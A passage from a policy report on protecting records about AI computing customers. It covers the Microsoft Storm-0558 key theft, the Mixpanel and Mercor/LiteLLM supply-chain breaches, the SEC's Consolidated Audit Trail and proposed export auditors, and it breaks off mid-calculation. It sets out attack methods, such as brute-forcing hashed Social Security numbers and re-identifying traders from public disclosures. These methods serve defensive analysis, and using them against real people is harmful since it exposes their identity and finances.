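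The main bill in Congress would keep security standards voluntary. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced it in September 2026. It would set up a group of officials, carriers and experts to write best practices within 18 months and review them every two years, according to Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*. Independent assessors could certify carriers that wanted certification. Cruz argues that rigid federal mandates quickly go out of date. Detailed technical rules do, but a duty to install patches hardly would. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill in November while Democrats boycotted the meeting. Its future is uncertain because Democrats take control of the committee in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*.

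Leaving AI computing records with the providers would raise the same question of who would make the least secure provider improve. The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have set some minimum standards, but it never took effect. A government could inspect one vetting body more thoroughly than 40 providers. But it would still have to inspect the providers, because a spy who found the vetting body too well defended could go after the providers' original files instead.

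## Microsoft, Mixpanel and Mercor: suppliers shared by many organisations

The Salt Typhoon hackers had to get into each phone company's network, even if similar routers made the work easier. Hackers can skip most of that work when their targets share a supplier. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of 22 organisations using one key stolen from Microsoft. The organisations kept their email separate and managed their own accounts, but they all relied on Microsoft to check who was logging in. A breach of a shared supplier could likewise expose the customer files of several compute providers, even if each provider kept its files separate.

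### One key for every mailbox

When someone logs in to an email service, it gives their browser a token, a small piece of data that identifies the account, so they don't have to enter a password each time they open a message. To prevent forgery, the provider signs every token with a signing key, which is a long secret number. The mail server can check the signature with a matching public number, which cannot be used to create new signatures. If the signature is valid, the server opens the mailbox.

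Someone who steals the signing key can make a token for any account it covers, without a password. Two-factor authentication, the control that OPM most needed, would not have helped here, because the server accepts the token as proof that the account's owner has already passed the login checks.

The fullest public account of the theft is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major hacks, interviewed 20 organisations about this one. The hackers, known as Storm-0558, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail.

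Microsoft should have retired the key long before 2023. It rarely replaced its consumer keys, and did so by hand. It had planned to retire this one in March 2021 but postponed it. After a large outage linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alarm to alert the right staff that an old key was still in use.

The key should also have been useless for government email, because Microsoft managed consumer and business keys in separate systems. But at customers' request, Microsoft had provided a single online list of valid keys of both kinds, without properly updating the software that checked tokens. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, so accepted any valid Microsoft signature, even one made with a consumer key.

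With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The Cyber Safety Review Board adds that the key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud services, and some other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft logins. The hackers got into only 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the US. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft thinks they held back to avoid detection.

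Their targets included the US ambassador to China and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department writes the export rules for AI chips and was about to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. If a vetting body had existed then and had emailed its conclusions to her department, a spy could have learned which AI customers were under suspicion without access to the body's own files. The body could let officials read its conclusions only on its own system, but the officials would probably still discuss them by email.

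### The customer who noticed

The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that flagged unusual access to mailboxes, for instance by a program that did not normally open them. The team noticed unusual activity on 15 June 2023 and received further alerts the next day. The alert had been wrong before, and the activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft took another ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens.

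The alert relied on a log of who had opened which messages, and Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had one. Microsoft could switch the log on for them afterwards, but it could not recover records it had never made. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, and later found that they had had access since at least 6 June.

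Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, which gives a dwell time of 31 days, far shorter than in the breaches at OPM, Equifax or Starwood. The true figure may be higher, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, and a search of them in mid-June would find nothing from before mid-May.

Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and it had trouble reaching them. Some mistook its warnings for spam. Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee, received an email telling him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. He learned what had happened when the FBI contacted him a month later. British investigators followed Microsoft's first theory and spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, which turned out to have played no part in the breach.

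If a thief used a supplier's key to read a compute provider's files, an AI developer using that provider would depend on it to learn of the theft, and the provider would depend on the supplier. A provider can reduce its dependence on the supplier by requiring full access logs in its contract. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that all cloud companies supply such logs free and keep them for at least six months.

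### How the other cloud companies compared

The board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". This criticism is better supported than the similar one of OPM, because the board could cite large competitors that already had better defences. The last column of this table is inferred from the designs those competitors described.

| Company | How it guarded logins, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board | What a thief with one stolen key could open |
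|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in 2023 | One key signed tokens for all consumer accounts | Almost any mailbox, because of the flaw |
| Google | Recorded tokens in a database when it issued them, wherever possible | Nothing that used the database, since a forged token would not be listed |
| Amazon | Gave each customer separate keys, and each signature allowed one specific action | Part of one customer's account |
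| Oracle | Gave each customer its own pair of keys | One customer's account |

The other three companies provided their own descriptions, which the board does not appear to have tested. They also concern how customers log in to their accounts. A company could secure customer logins well and still keep its billing records, or copies of directors' passports collected for a KYC check, on a badly protected internal system.

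Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key, though Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 Microsoft told the public that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. By November it had admitted to the US Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the board had questioned it repeatedly, so customers spent six months thinking that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

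Storm-0558 had already broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the laptop of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft believes the hackers took login-related data then and that the two intrusions are connected, but it has no direct evidence of a connection.

### What Microsoft changed

By early July 2023 Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key, fixed the flaw and replaced its other signing keys. In November it announced a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to clear out old technology and strengthen basic security. He was a member of the board that had just criticised the company, so his praise carries some weight. Later in 2024 Microsoft said it was replacing its signing keys automatically and keeping them in isolated hardware. If Microsoft has described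 those changes accurately, they deal directly with the problem of the old key.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers had got into some of its corporate email, and it later added that they had reached some of its source code. The US government says the group responsible belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2025 Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers were exploiting flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Both cases show that states keep targeting Microsoft's products, presumably because one success can give them access to many organisations, though they don't show that the login system is still weak.

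Outsiders have little evidence for judging Microsoft's repairs. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so they could not later check whether the company had followed their advice.

### Mixpanel: who uses OpenAI's platform

Microsoft is an obvious target, but smaller suppliers also hold useful information about AI companies' customers. OpenAI used Mixpanel to measure how people moved around the website where developers manage their access to its models. Many of those developers work for businesses that build products on the models, and most had probably never thought about Mixpanel.

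The hackers first sent Mixpanel's employees text messages meant to trick them into giving up their logins, according to heise online's *OpenAI reports data theft at web analytics service provider Mixpanel*. Mixpanel detected the campaign on 8 November 2025 and found that the hackers had gained access to some of its systems, as SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) also reports.

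OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the company's own account. Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had exported a set of data, and it gave OpenAI a copy on 25 November. The data could include:

- the name and email address on an account
- the user's approximate location, down to the city
- the browser and operating system
- the website the user had come from
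- ID numbers for the user or their organisation

OpenAI said the attacker got no passwords, payment details, identity documents, chats or records of how much anyone had used its models. It did not disclose how many people or organisations were affected, or how many other clients Mixpanel had. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. There is no public sign that a state was involved.

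In the terms used for AI computing customers, the attacker got part of an identity record and none of the workload record. The loss was modest, but a spy could use the data. A work email address usually reveals the employer, so the list would show which companies were using OpenAI's models and whom to contact there. OpenAI warned its customers to expect convincing fake emails. The attacker also had a 16-day head start between the discovery of the export and the day OpenAI received the data and could begin to work out whom to warn.

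The simplest defence would have been to give Mixpanel less data. An analytics firm can count visits and see where people get stuck even if each user is identified only by a random number, and only OpenAI needs to know which number belongs to whom. After the breach, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers. A compute provider or vetting body would want to review its suppliers before opening its website, particularly if customers uploaded company papers there.

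### Mercor: secrets from rival AI developers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that hackers had broken into the company, which was then three years old. Its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Such a firm learns what competing developers are trying to teach their models, which they would not tell one another. In that respect, Mercor resembles a vetting body more than Microsoft or Mixpanel does.

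The hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services and that programmers download millions of times a day. On 24 March 2026 someone published two malicious versions of it, designed to steal passwords and digital keys from any machine that installed them. LiteLLM's developers traced this to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) describes LiteLLM as a code-scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy, which suggests how hard it is to keep track of a chain of software suppliers.

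The poisoned versions were available for only about 40 minutes. In that time they may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to researchers cited in eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). That comes to

2,500 ÷ (40 × 60 seconds) = about 1 organisation per second.

According to CPO Magazine, the researchers warned that they had counted exposed credentials rather than confirmed break-ins, so the number of organisations that lost data is probably much lower.

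A custodian that waited a day before installing routine updates would have avoided the poisoned versions. Delaying updates can also be dangerous, as Equifax found, but a custodian could install urgent fixes without waiting and the rest after others had tried them.

The intruder had access to Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, and six days is short compared with the earlier breaches. But the access may have ended because the hackers had finished, rather than because Mercor detected them, since an extortion gang called Lapsus$ announced the theft on 30 March.

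Mercor has not published a list of the stolen data. The gang claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and posted samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The stolen files appear to include identity documents and recordings of faces and voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, though Mercor had not confirmed the gang's claims. Mercor (2026) reported after its investigation that the theft had affected sensitive information on "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It did not say how many clients were affected, but said the effect on their information was also very limited because many of them have the work done on their own systems.

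That arrangement is a good one if it worked as Mercor says, because a supplier cannot lose files that stay with the client. A vetting body could similarly examine the most sensitive documents on the provider's premises and take away only its conclusion.

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, and Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta as a client because of the breach. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Both statements can be true if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. By July, Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, so the breach does not appear to have hurt it much.

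In April 2026 a small group of outsiders reportedly reached Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they combined a contractor's access with details about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor. If the account is right, this is an example of linkage. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

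No state appears to have been behind the Mercor theft. Researchers link the poisoned software to a hacking group called TeamPCP, which is thought to work with Lapsus$, and both groups want money. But a state could have bought the data. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports that it was allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than Mercor pays its experts in a day. He argues, plausibly, that suppliers like Mercor could be a weak link in American competition with China, but he acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much of the valuable training data was stolen.

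LiteLLM, the shared tool, remains a risk. It strengthened its release process after March, but on 21 October 2026 an attacker got through the new defences and another poisoned version went out. LiteLLM (2026) said the attacker had to defeat several independent controls, which suggests the improvements made the attack harder. It also said businesses using its private paid edition were unaffected.

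### How dispersed the records really are

The records are less scattered than they look from a list of compute providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the world market for cloud computing of all kinds, and the few largest training runs could be even more concentrated. Newer specialists such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI chips, add to the number of companies that hold records, but some of their biggest customers are other cloud companies, such as Microsoft, which has been one of CoreWeave's largest.

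Such arrangements split a customer's records between companies, which could help or hurt the customer's security. Suppose a developer rents chips from a large cloud company, which rents them in turn from a specialist. The specialist knows the building, the number of chips and how heavily they are used, but its customer file names only the cloud company, which knows who the developer is. Someone who stole the specialist's records would see a very large training run but not whose it was, unless they also stole the cloud company's records or matched the run with public information. A reseller that takes small orders and buys the capacity elsewhere creates the same split. But if every company in the chain has to know the final customer, as the US rule of November 2026 encourages, each will hold a copy of the identity record, and a thief could steal it from whichever company is least secure.

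It is hard to say which of them is least secure, and neither age nor size is a good guide. The board's comparison covered four of the largest cloud companies, and there seems to be no public equivalent for the specialists or resellers. A young company may have few security staff, but it also has few old systems, and the Microsoft login system that failed was more than 20 years old. Mercor was young and well funded, but hackers still got in through a common free tool.

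The Cyber Safety Review Board proposed that CISA ask the major cloud companies every year which of the recommended safeguards they use, and publish the answers, including any refusals. The survey would cost little and help customers compare providers. But it would cover only major companies that serve the US government, so it would miss a specialist that rents 20,000 chips to one AI developer and has no government contracts. A rule on AI computing could extend the survey to every provider with more than a certain number of chips.

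Such a survey should also cover which suppliers the providers share. Forty providers might keep separate customer databases while 25 of them let their staff log in through Microsoft. A stolen signing key that worked on those databases would expose the records of all 25, and of a vetting body too if it used the same login service. The body could run its own login system, but a small staff might do that worse than Microsoft does. A more promising defence would be to encrypt the files with a key that the login supplier never holds. Storm-0558 could read the stolen email because Microsoft's servers gave readable messages to anyone with a valid token. If the files were separately encrypted, a thief with a forged token would get only data he could not read, though he could still steal the encryption key from any computer on which the staff opened the files.

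## The Consolidated Audit Trail: a central database that was made to hold less

Besides protecting data with encryption and separate logins, a custodian can keep less of it. American regulators have tried this with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of every order to buy or sell a share or listed option in the US. Since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has removed almost all of CAT's requirements to collect information that directly identifies investors, but it has kept a code that links each investor's trades.

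### One record of every order

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in one afternoon. The Dow Jones index fell by around 9% and big companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value within minutes, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Regulators took months to piece together what had happened, because each exchange and broker kept its own records. It was impractical to follow an order as brokers rerouted it, combined it with others or split it up, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), issued in January.

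In 2012 the SEC told the stock exchanges and FINRA, the body through which brokers regulate themselves, to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It approved their plan in November 2016. CAT now has 29 joint owners, according to the law firm Katten's commentary *Letting the CAT in*. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, such as an order being placed or cancelled.

The SEC faced much the same problem as a regulator trying to add up one AI developer's computing across several providers. A trader who wanted to push down a share price without attracting attention could sell 300,000 shares through each of three brokers, and only someone who knew that one person held all three accounts would see a sale of 900,000.

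### Why regulators wanted names

CAT originally had two parts. One held the orders, with a code in place of each customer's name. The other, the customer database, held names, addresses and other personal details, and regulators needed separate permission to use it.

When their software flagged a suspicious trade, regulators could look up the code in the customer database to find out who had made it. They could also search for a person, such as an executive accused in a tip of trading on secrets, and find that person's trades. Some investigations ended there, without anyone having to contact a broker. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it acknowledged that a breach could lead to identity theft, but it thought the benefits justified the risk. It relied on safeguards such as separate storage and logs of every search.

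The brokers disagreed. SIFMA (2025), their main trade association, says it expressed strong concerns for a decade, and members of Congress also objected. Critics could cite the OPM breach from the start and the Equifax breach soon after.

The SEC then weakened its own case for asking brokers to send their customers' details to a new system. In September 2017, 13 days after Equifax announced its breach, the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its system for company filings, in 2016. They had used a flaw in the part where companies submit test filings. Some test filings contained real results that the companies had not yet published, and US authorities later alleged that traders made over $4 million by using them. The motive was apparently money rather than espionage. The SEC had found and fixed the flaw in 2016 but misjudged the break-in, taking until August 2017 to learn that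 anyone might have profited.

The SEC kept the database but eventually reversed its position on collecting names. Its January order lists mostly the harms of ordinary crime, such as a thief impersonating an investor to empty an account, or victims suing. The order attributes the threat to "cybercriminals and bad actors". It does not discuss what a foreign intelligence service might do with the trading data, and a design that protects investors from fraud may not protect them from espionage.

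### Four rounds of removal

| When | What the SEC removed | Whose data | What still identified customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social Security numbers, exact birth dates, account numbers | People | Names, addresses, years of birth |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses, years of birth, if the broker chose to stop sending them | People with a US Social Security or taxpayer number | Full details of foreigners and companies |
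| January 2026 | The same details for everyone else, companies' tax numbers, and the old records | All customers | Public codes for some companies, and special numbers for large traders |
| March 2026 | Those public codes and large-trader numbers, and the customer database itself | All customers | Only the customer code and some facts about the account |

The 2020 change removed the most dangerous item, the Social Security number, and introduced the customer code in its present form.

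In its 2025 exemption order, the SEC said the code had proved effective and the benefits of collecting names "no longer justify the associated risks". Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025) reports that the agency was worried that thieves could use the details to pose as a customer or a broker.

The 2025 exemption was a poor compromise because it was optional. Many brokers kept sending names because changing their systems would cost money. By September 2025, only about 12% of the customer records contained the dummy values that CAT's operators had suggested instead. Nobody had to correct old entries any more, so regulators could not tell which addresses were still right. CAT therefore held enough personal data to be worth stealing, even as that data became less useful to regulators.

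The January 2026 order dealt with this by extending the change to all customers and requiring the operators to delete what they already had. It covered companies' records too, because they often contained the names, addresses and birth dates of individuals. The SEC also removed companies' tax numbers, partly because they have nine digits, like Social Security numbers, and a broker might enter one in place of the other by mistake.

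An SEC rule requires exchanges to preserve their records, so the agency had to exempt them from it before they could lawfully delete the old ones. The operators planned to hide the names from regulators first, then stop processing new ones, then reject them, and erase the stored names only after moving everything else to a new system. On their schedule, some names could remain in storage into 2027, although officials already describe the reporting of personal data as permanently over.

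In March a second order, also titled *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), went further and abolished the customer database. A smaller reference database will replace it, listing each account's code, type, opening and closing dates, branch, and sales representative, as well as the customer's role in the account.

The SEC has also shortened the history that CAT keeps. Operators originally stored data for six years. In September 2025 the SEC let them delete data older than five years, according to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), and in March 2026 it let them delete data older than three, according to an SEC announcement (2026). The agency did this mainly to save money, but it also halves the period that a thief could study.

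### How the customer code works

Suppose Ruth Keller, the fictional engineer whose files a spy matched in an earlier example, has accounts with two brokers. CAT gives both accounts the same code without collecting her Social Security number.

1. Broker A puts her number through a hash, a calculation that turns any input into a fixed-length string of characters. The same number always produces the same string, and a number that differs by one digit produces a completely different one. There is no formula for working backwards from the string to the number.
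2. Broker A sends the string to a separate part of CAT, apart from her other details.
3. That part of CAT checks whether it has seen the string before. It has not, so it creates a customer code for her and stores the string and the code together.
4. CAT attaches the customer code to Keller's account with Broker A, and then to every order from that account. Broker A never learns the code.
5. When Broker B hashes her number, it gets the same string. CAT recognises it and attaches the same customer code to her second account.

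A regulator can now see that one customer is trading through both brokers, but not that the customer is Ruth Keller. To learn her name, the regulator asks either broker who owns the account. The SEC considers the ability to follow a customer across brokers one of CAT's main advances over the old records, and refused to give it up when it gave up the names.

### Who can reverse it

A hash is hard to reverse only if there are too many possible inputs to try. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most

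10^9 = 1 billion

of them. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that a thief could hash all of them, make a list, and look up each stolen string in it. A good graphics card can calculate more than a billion of these hashes a second, so making the list would take about as long as reading this sentence.

The usual defence is to add a secret value to the data before hashing it. For CAT, every broker would need to use the same value, or Keller's two brokers would produce different strings for her and CAT could not link them. A secret shared by every broker in the country would probably leak before long.

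The Forum asked whether CAT could delete the strings after creating the codes. Its operators replied that the system would stop working without them, because it could not match a returning customer to her existing code and would give her a new one each time. They said they kept the strings in an isolated database that only a few staff could access, temporarily, to fix problems. The SEC accepted this in January.

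The strings are necessary in this design, but they are thinly disguised Social Security numbers, so it is a stretch to say that CAT no longer stores such numbers. It is also less clear than before how isolated the strings will be. The SEC's March order deletes the definition of the separate subsystem from CAT's rules and lists the strings among the contents of the new reference database, although the order's reasoning still mentions the subsystem.

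| Who | What they can see | Can they tell that a code belongs to Keller? |
|---|---|---|
| Her broker | Her name, number and own account, but not the code | No |
| A regulator | The code and all her orders | Yes, by asking a broker or by entering her number |
| A thief with only the orders | The code and all her orders | Only by recognising her trades |
| A thief with the orders and the strings | The same, plus the string behind the code | Yes, by hashing every possible number |

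The regulator's second method comes from the March order, which requires CAT to offer a tool that turns a known Social Security number into a customer code. Investigators need the tool because they often start with a suspect. But an intruder with a regulator's login could use it too, without stealing the strings. A spy with the OPM files already has the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people he is interested in, and would only have to type them in. The obvious precaution is to limit how many numbers one user can look up in a day. The lack of a similar limit helped the thieves at Equifax.

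### What a thief would still get

No breach of CAT appears to have become public. That is mildly encouraging, but a breach could have gone undetected, as the one at Starwood did for more than four years.

Someone who stole the orders would have up to three years of every investor's trades in American shares and options. People can be recognised from what they do, so the New York Stock Exchange's lawyers were too optimistic when they told the SEC that the customer codes "pose no cybersecurity or privacy risk" because they contain no personal information.

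Directors of listed companies are the easiest to recognise. American law requires them to report trades in their own company's shares, and anyone can read the reports. If a director discloses that she sold 12,500 shares at $81.37 on 3 March, a thief can search the stolen records for that sale and will probably find only one match. That record contains her code, which he can use to find all her other trades.

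Members of Congress disclose their trades less precisely, giving a range of values, but a few trades may still be enough. Suppose CAT covers 50 million people, one in 1,000 of them bought a given share on a given day, and a senator has disclosed three such purchases. The number of other people who would match all three by chance is

50,000,000 × (1/1,000)^3 = 0.05,

so a customer who matches is very probably the senator. People do copy each other, and many buy the same popular shares, so a careful thief would want a few more trades to be sure. He would usually have them.

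SIFMA made a similar complaint about the regulators. Once an official learns who is behind a code for one investigation, he can in theory follow that person's trading indefinitely, even if the investigation finds nothing. The SEC answered that its rules restrict the use of the data and that CAT logs searches. Those safeguards help against an official who misuses his access, but not against someone who has stolen a copy of the data. Changing people's codes from time to time would limit the damage, because a code linked to a person this year would not identify that person's trades next year. CAT had a feature called code rotation that, judging by its name, did something like this, but the March order abolishes it along with the customer database.

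### What regulators can no longer do

Regulators now have to ask a broker for a name that they could once look up. The exchanges and FINRA, which run CAT, think the delay will rarely matter. SEC staff found that the delay can be material, but said it generally does not hold up investigations much.

Tips are harder to pursue. If someone reports that John Smith of Denver is trading on inside information, a regulator who has neither his Social Security number nor the name of his broker cannot search for him in CAT. The regulator could write to hundreds of brokers, most of which have never had him as a customer. The SEC admits that this might be impractical and that regulators may have to drop or change some of their work. Asking brokers also reveals the investigation, and the agency concedes that losing foreigners' details could delay "swift and covert actions".

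The code is particularly unreliable for foreign customers because it depends on a document number. A foreigner who shows one broker a passport and another a driving licence may get two codes. CAT could once detect this by comparing names, addresses and birth years, but it will no longer hold them. The operators have told brokers which document to use in such cases, which should help with honest customers, but someone hiding a large position would use different documents.

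Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the January change for these reasons. It also argued that the change would do little for privacy, because hackers could still steal the same details from brokers and banks. The SEC replied that it was dealing with the risk it could control. The SEC had the better argument about theft from CAT, but Better Markets was right that the change would have real drawbacks for regulators, which the SEC did not seriously dispute.

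Personal data could also accumulate outside CAT. To get names, regulators use "electronic blue sheets", a system decades older than CAT in which brokers answer requests for trading records. Blue sheets contain large amounts of personal data, including unhashed Social Security numbers. The exchanges have resumed using them since the 2025 exemption, and the Financial Information Forum expects many more requests. Each request should involve far fewer people than CAT's customer database did, but if regulators keep the answers, they will gradually build smaller, less protected collections of the same data in several places. The SEC has urged the industry to build a safer way of requesting one customer's details at a time, and SIFMA was still asking for a plan in March 2026. It would have been wiser to build this before removing the names from CAT.

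### Money and control

CAT has cost far more to run than expected. The SEC estimated $55.8 million a year in 2016, but the original 2025 budget was about $249 million. Later cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, nearly three times the estimate, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Most of the growth came from the volume of trading data rather than from customers' names.

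Still, removing the names saves money. The operators expected the January change to save $7 million to $9 million a year after a one-off cost of $4.5 million to $5.5 million. Even on the least favourable figures, they would recover the cost in

5.5 ÷ 7 = 0.79 years,

or a little over nine months, although this ignores what brokers spend on changing their own systems. The savings probably help to explain why the names went when they did. Critics had made the security argument for years, and it made much faster progress once the SEC was also under pressure to cut the budget.

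Part of that pressure came from the courts. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out CAT's funding arrangement after a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities. Plaintiffs in a separate class action in Texas claim the database is unconstitutional. The judge paused the case that month to let the SEC finish reviewing CAT, according to Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*.

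On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of CAT and funding it with money from Congress. Brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* had reported in August that such changes were unlikely before late 2027. SIFMA, which spent a decade warning about the security of the data, supports the idea in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* because it thinks the present owners have let costs run out of control. The proposal lets the SEC appoint someone else to operate the system, and the most sensitive records should be gone by the time it takes control, so the SEC may be a less odd choice of custodian than its loss of the EDGAR files suggests. The proposed rule would not require brokers to report names again, but a later SEC could change that, and brokers will still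 have the data to send.

### Companies are easier to recognise

CAT's codes protect companies less well than individuals. When the SEC removed company names in January 2026, it left in legal entity identifiers, which anyone can look up in a public register. About 36,000 of the 144,000 foreign companies in CAT (25%) had one, as did nearly 38,000 of the 4.2 million American companies (less than 1%), though these were probably among the larger ones. The March order removes the identifiers, but for some foreign companies the hash is computed from the identifier, so a thief could hash the whole public register and match the results to company names. For American companies the hash is computed from the tax number, which listed companies print on the front of their annual reports.

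A vetting body that used CAT's method for AI computing customers would have the same weakness. A thief with a list of the 40 largest developers' tax numbers would need to compute only 40 hashes. A secret value added to the hash would be easier to protect among a few dozen providers than among every broker in the country, but it would hide only the tax numbers. The size of a very large chip rental would often reveal the customer's name, whereas thousands of people may buy the same share on the same morning. The code would also fail to link a developer's rentals if they were made through several companies.

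## Proposals of 2026 for auditors of AI computing customers

While the SEC was removing names from its database, researchers and consultants who work on AI export controls were designing new collections of company records. Their proposals start from the weakness of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* notes that BIS has one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks a year on how buyers use controlled goods. Implementing the Remote Access Security Act would require more checks on cloud customers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Private firms could do much of the checking, but they would then become custodians of the records they examined.

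### Who would hold what

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published Grunewald's proposal in March 2026. It would require importers of AI chips to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would visit data centres at random, count the servers, inspect a few closely, and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies and start-ups could compete for the work.

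Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or

$2.5 million ÷ (70 × 12) = about $3,000 per inspection,

which leaves little for guarding what the inspectors bring back. But the whole cost is only about 0.005% of the price of the chips, so importers could easily afford to pay twice as much for an auditor with better security.

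The institute's August report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), recommends that BIS build an online compliance platform where companies would upload their customer checks. It also suggests a platform for cloud providers to share information so they can catch customers who split their computing among providers. BIS has not yet set up a system for accrediting auditors.

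The Commerce Department already approves private security consultants for some foreign sites. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal has this role at KAUST, a Saudi university with the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) recommends making such oversight a permanent part of the rules for large or risky sites. The firm discloses its KAUST role and says that its team, while at another firm, helped design a similar arrangement for the Abu Dhabi company G42. It asks readers to take these ties into account, and they have good reason to, because the firm is recommending a service it sells and its main evidence comes from two sites where its own people worked.

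| Arrangement | Who checks | What the checker would hold | What BIS would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors (March proposal) | Competing firms that BIS accredits | Inspection records on its own clients' chips and sites | Audit plans and evidence of suspected violations |
| Compliance platform (August report) | Exporters, cloud providers, auditors or BIS itself | Customer files and reports on them | Reports, signed forms, supporting materials and FLOP totals |
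| Site consultants (already at work) | A firm that the Commerce Department approves | Probably records of who uses the site and for which projects | Reports on whether the site meets its licence conditions |

The March proposal would spread the records across several auditors. But the number of firms able to do this work may stay small, since Alvarez & Marsal says that people who understand export law, AI security and cloud computing are scarce worldwide. If three consultancies oversaw 30 sites, each would hold the records of about ten and would in effect be a vetting body. Alvarez & Marsal lists concentration as an open question.

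### One customer's file

Avellar and Grunewald wrote their identity checks for chip exporters, but they expect that cloud providers could do similar checks if the law were extended to cover them. Suppose it is, and that Kestrel Bay, a fictional AI developer in Singapore, goes through every step in their report when it rents 30,000 H100 chips from a cloud provider.

The provider first collects Kestrel Bay's legal name, registration number and address. It also asks for the company's parents, subsidiaries and owners, its directors and top executives, the location of the chips, and what the company plans to do with them. Kestrel Bay must certify that it will not use the chips for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction. This list is shorter than Egan and Heim's because it leaves out home addresses, birth dates and passport numbers.

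Next, someone compares the names with five US government lists of restricted companies and people. This takes a lot of work, so the report suggests using commercial screening services, which can trace hidden owners through company filings. An accredited auditor then writes an audit report in a standard machine-readable format. It covers Kestrel Bay's owners, affiliations, sites and plans, the screening results, any red flags and how they were resolved, and a risk rating of low, medium or high.

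The provider uploads the auditor's report to the BIS platform, along with two forms and "supporting materials" for each. The first form confirms that the provider checked the lists and the owners and has no unresolved red flags. The second confirms that Kestrel Bay's declared use fits its line of business. BIS's software compares the uploads with licences and shipping records to look for missing reports, and officials review the high-risk cases.

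Twice a year the provider also reports how much computing Kestrel Bay has used. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If all 30,000 run for 180 days, or 15.6 million seconds, at a fifth of their top speed, the total is

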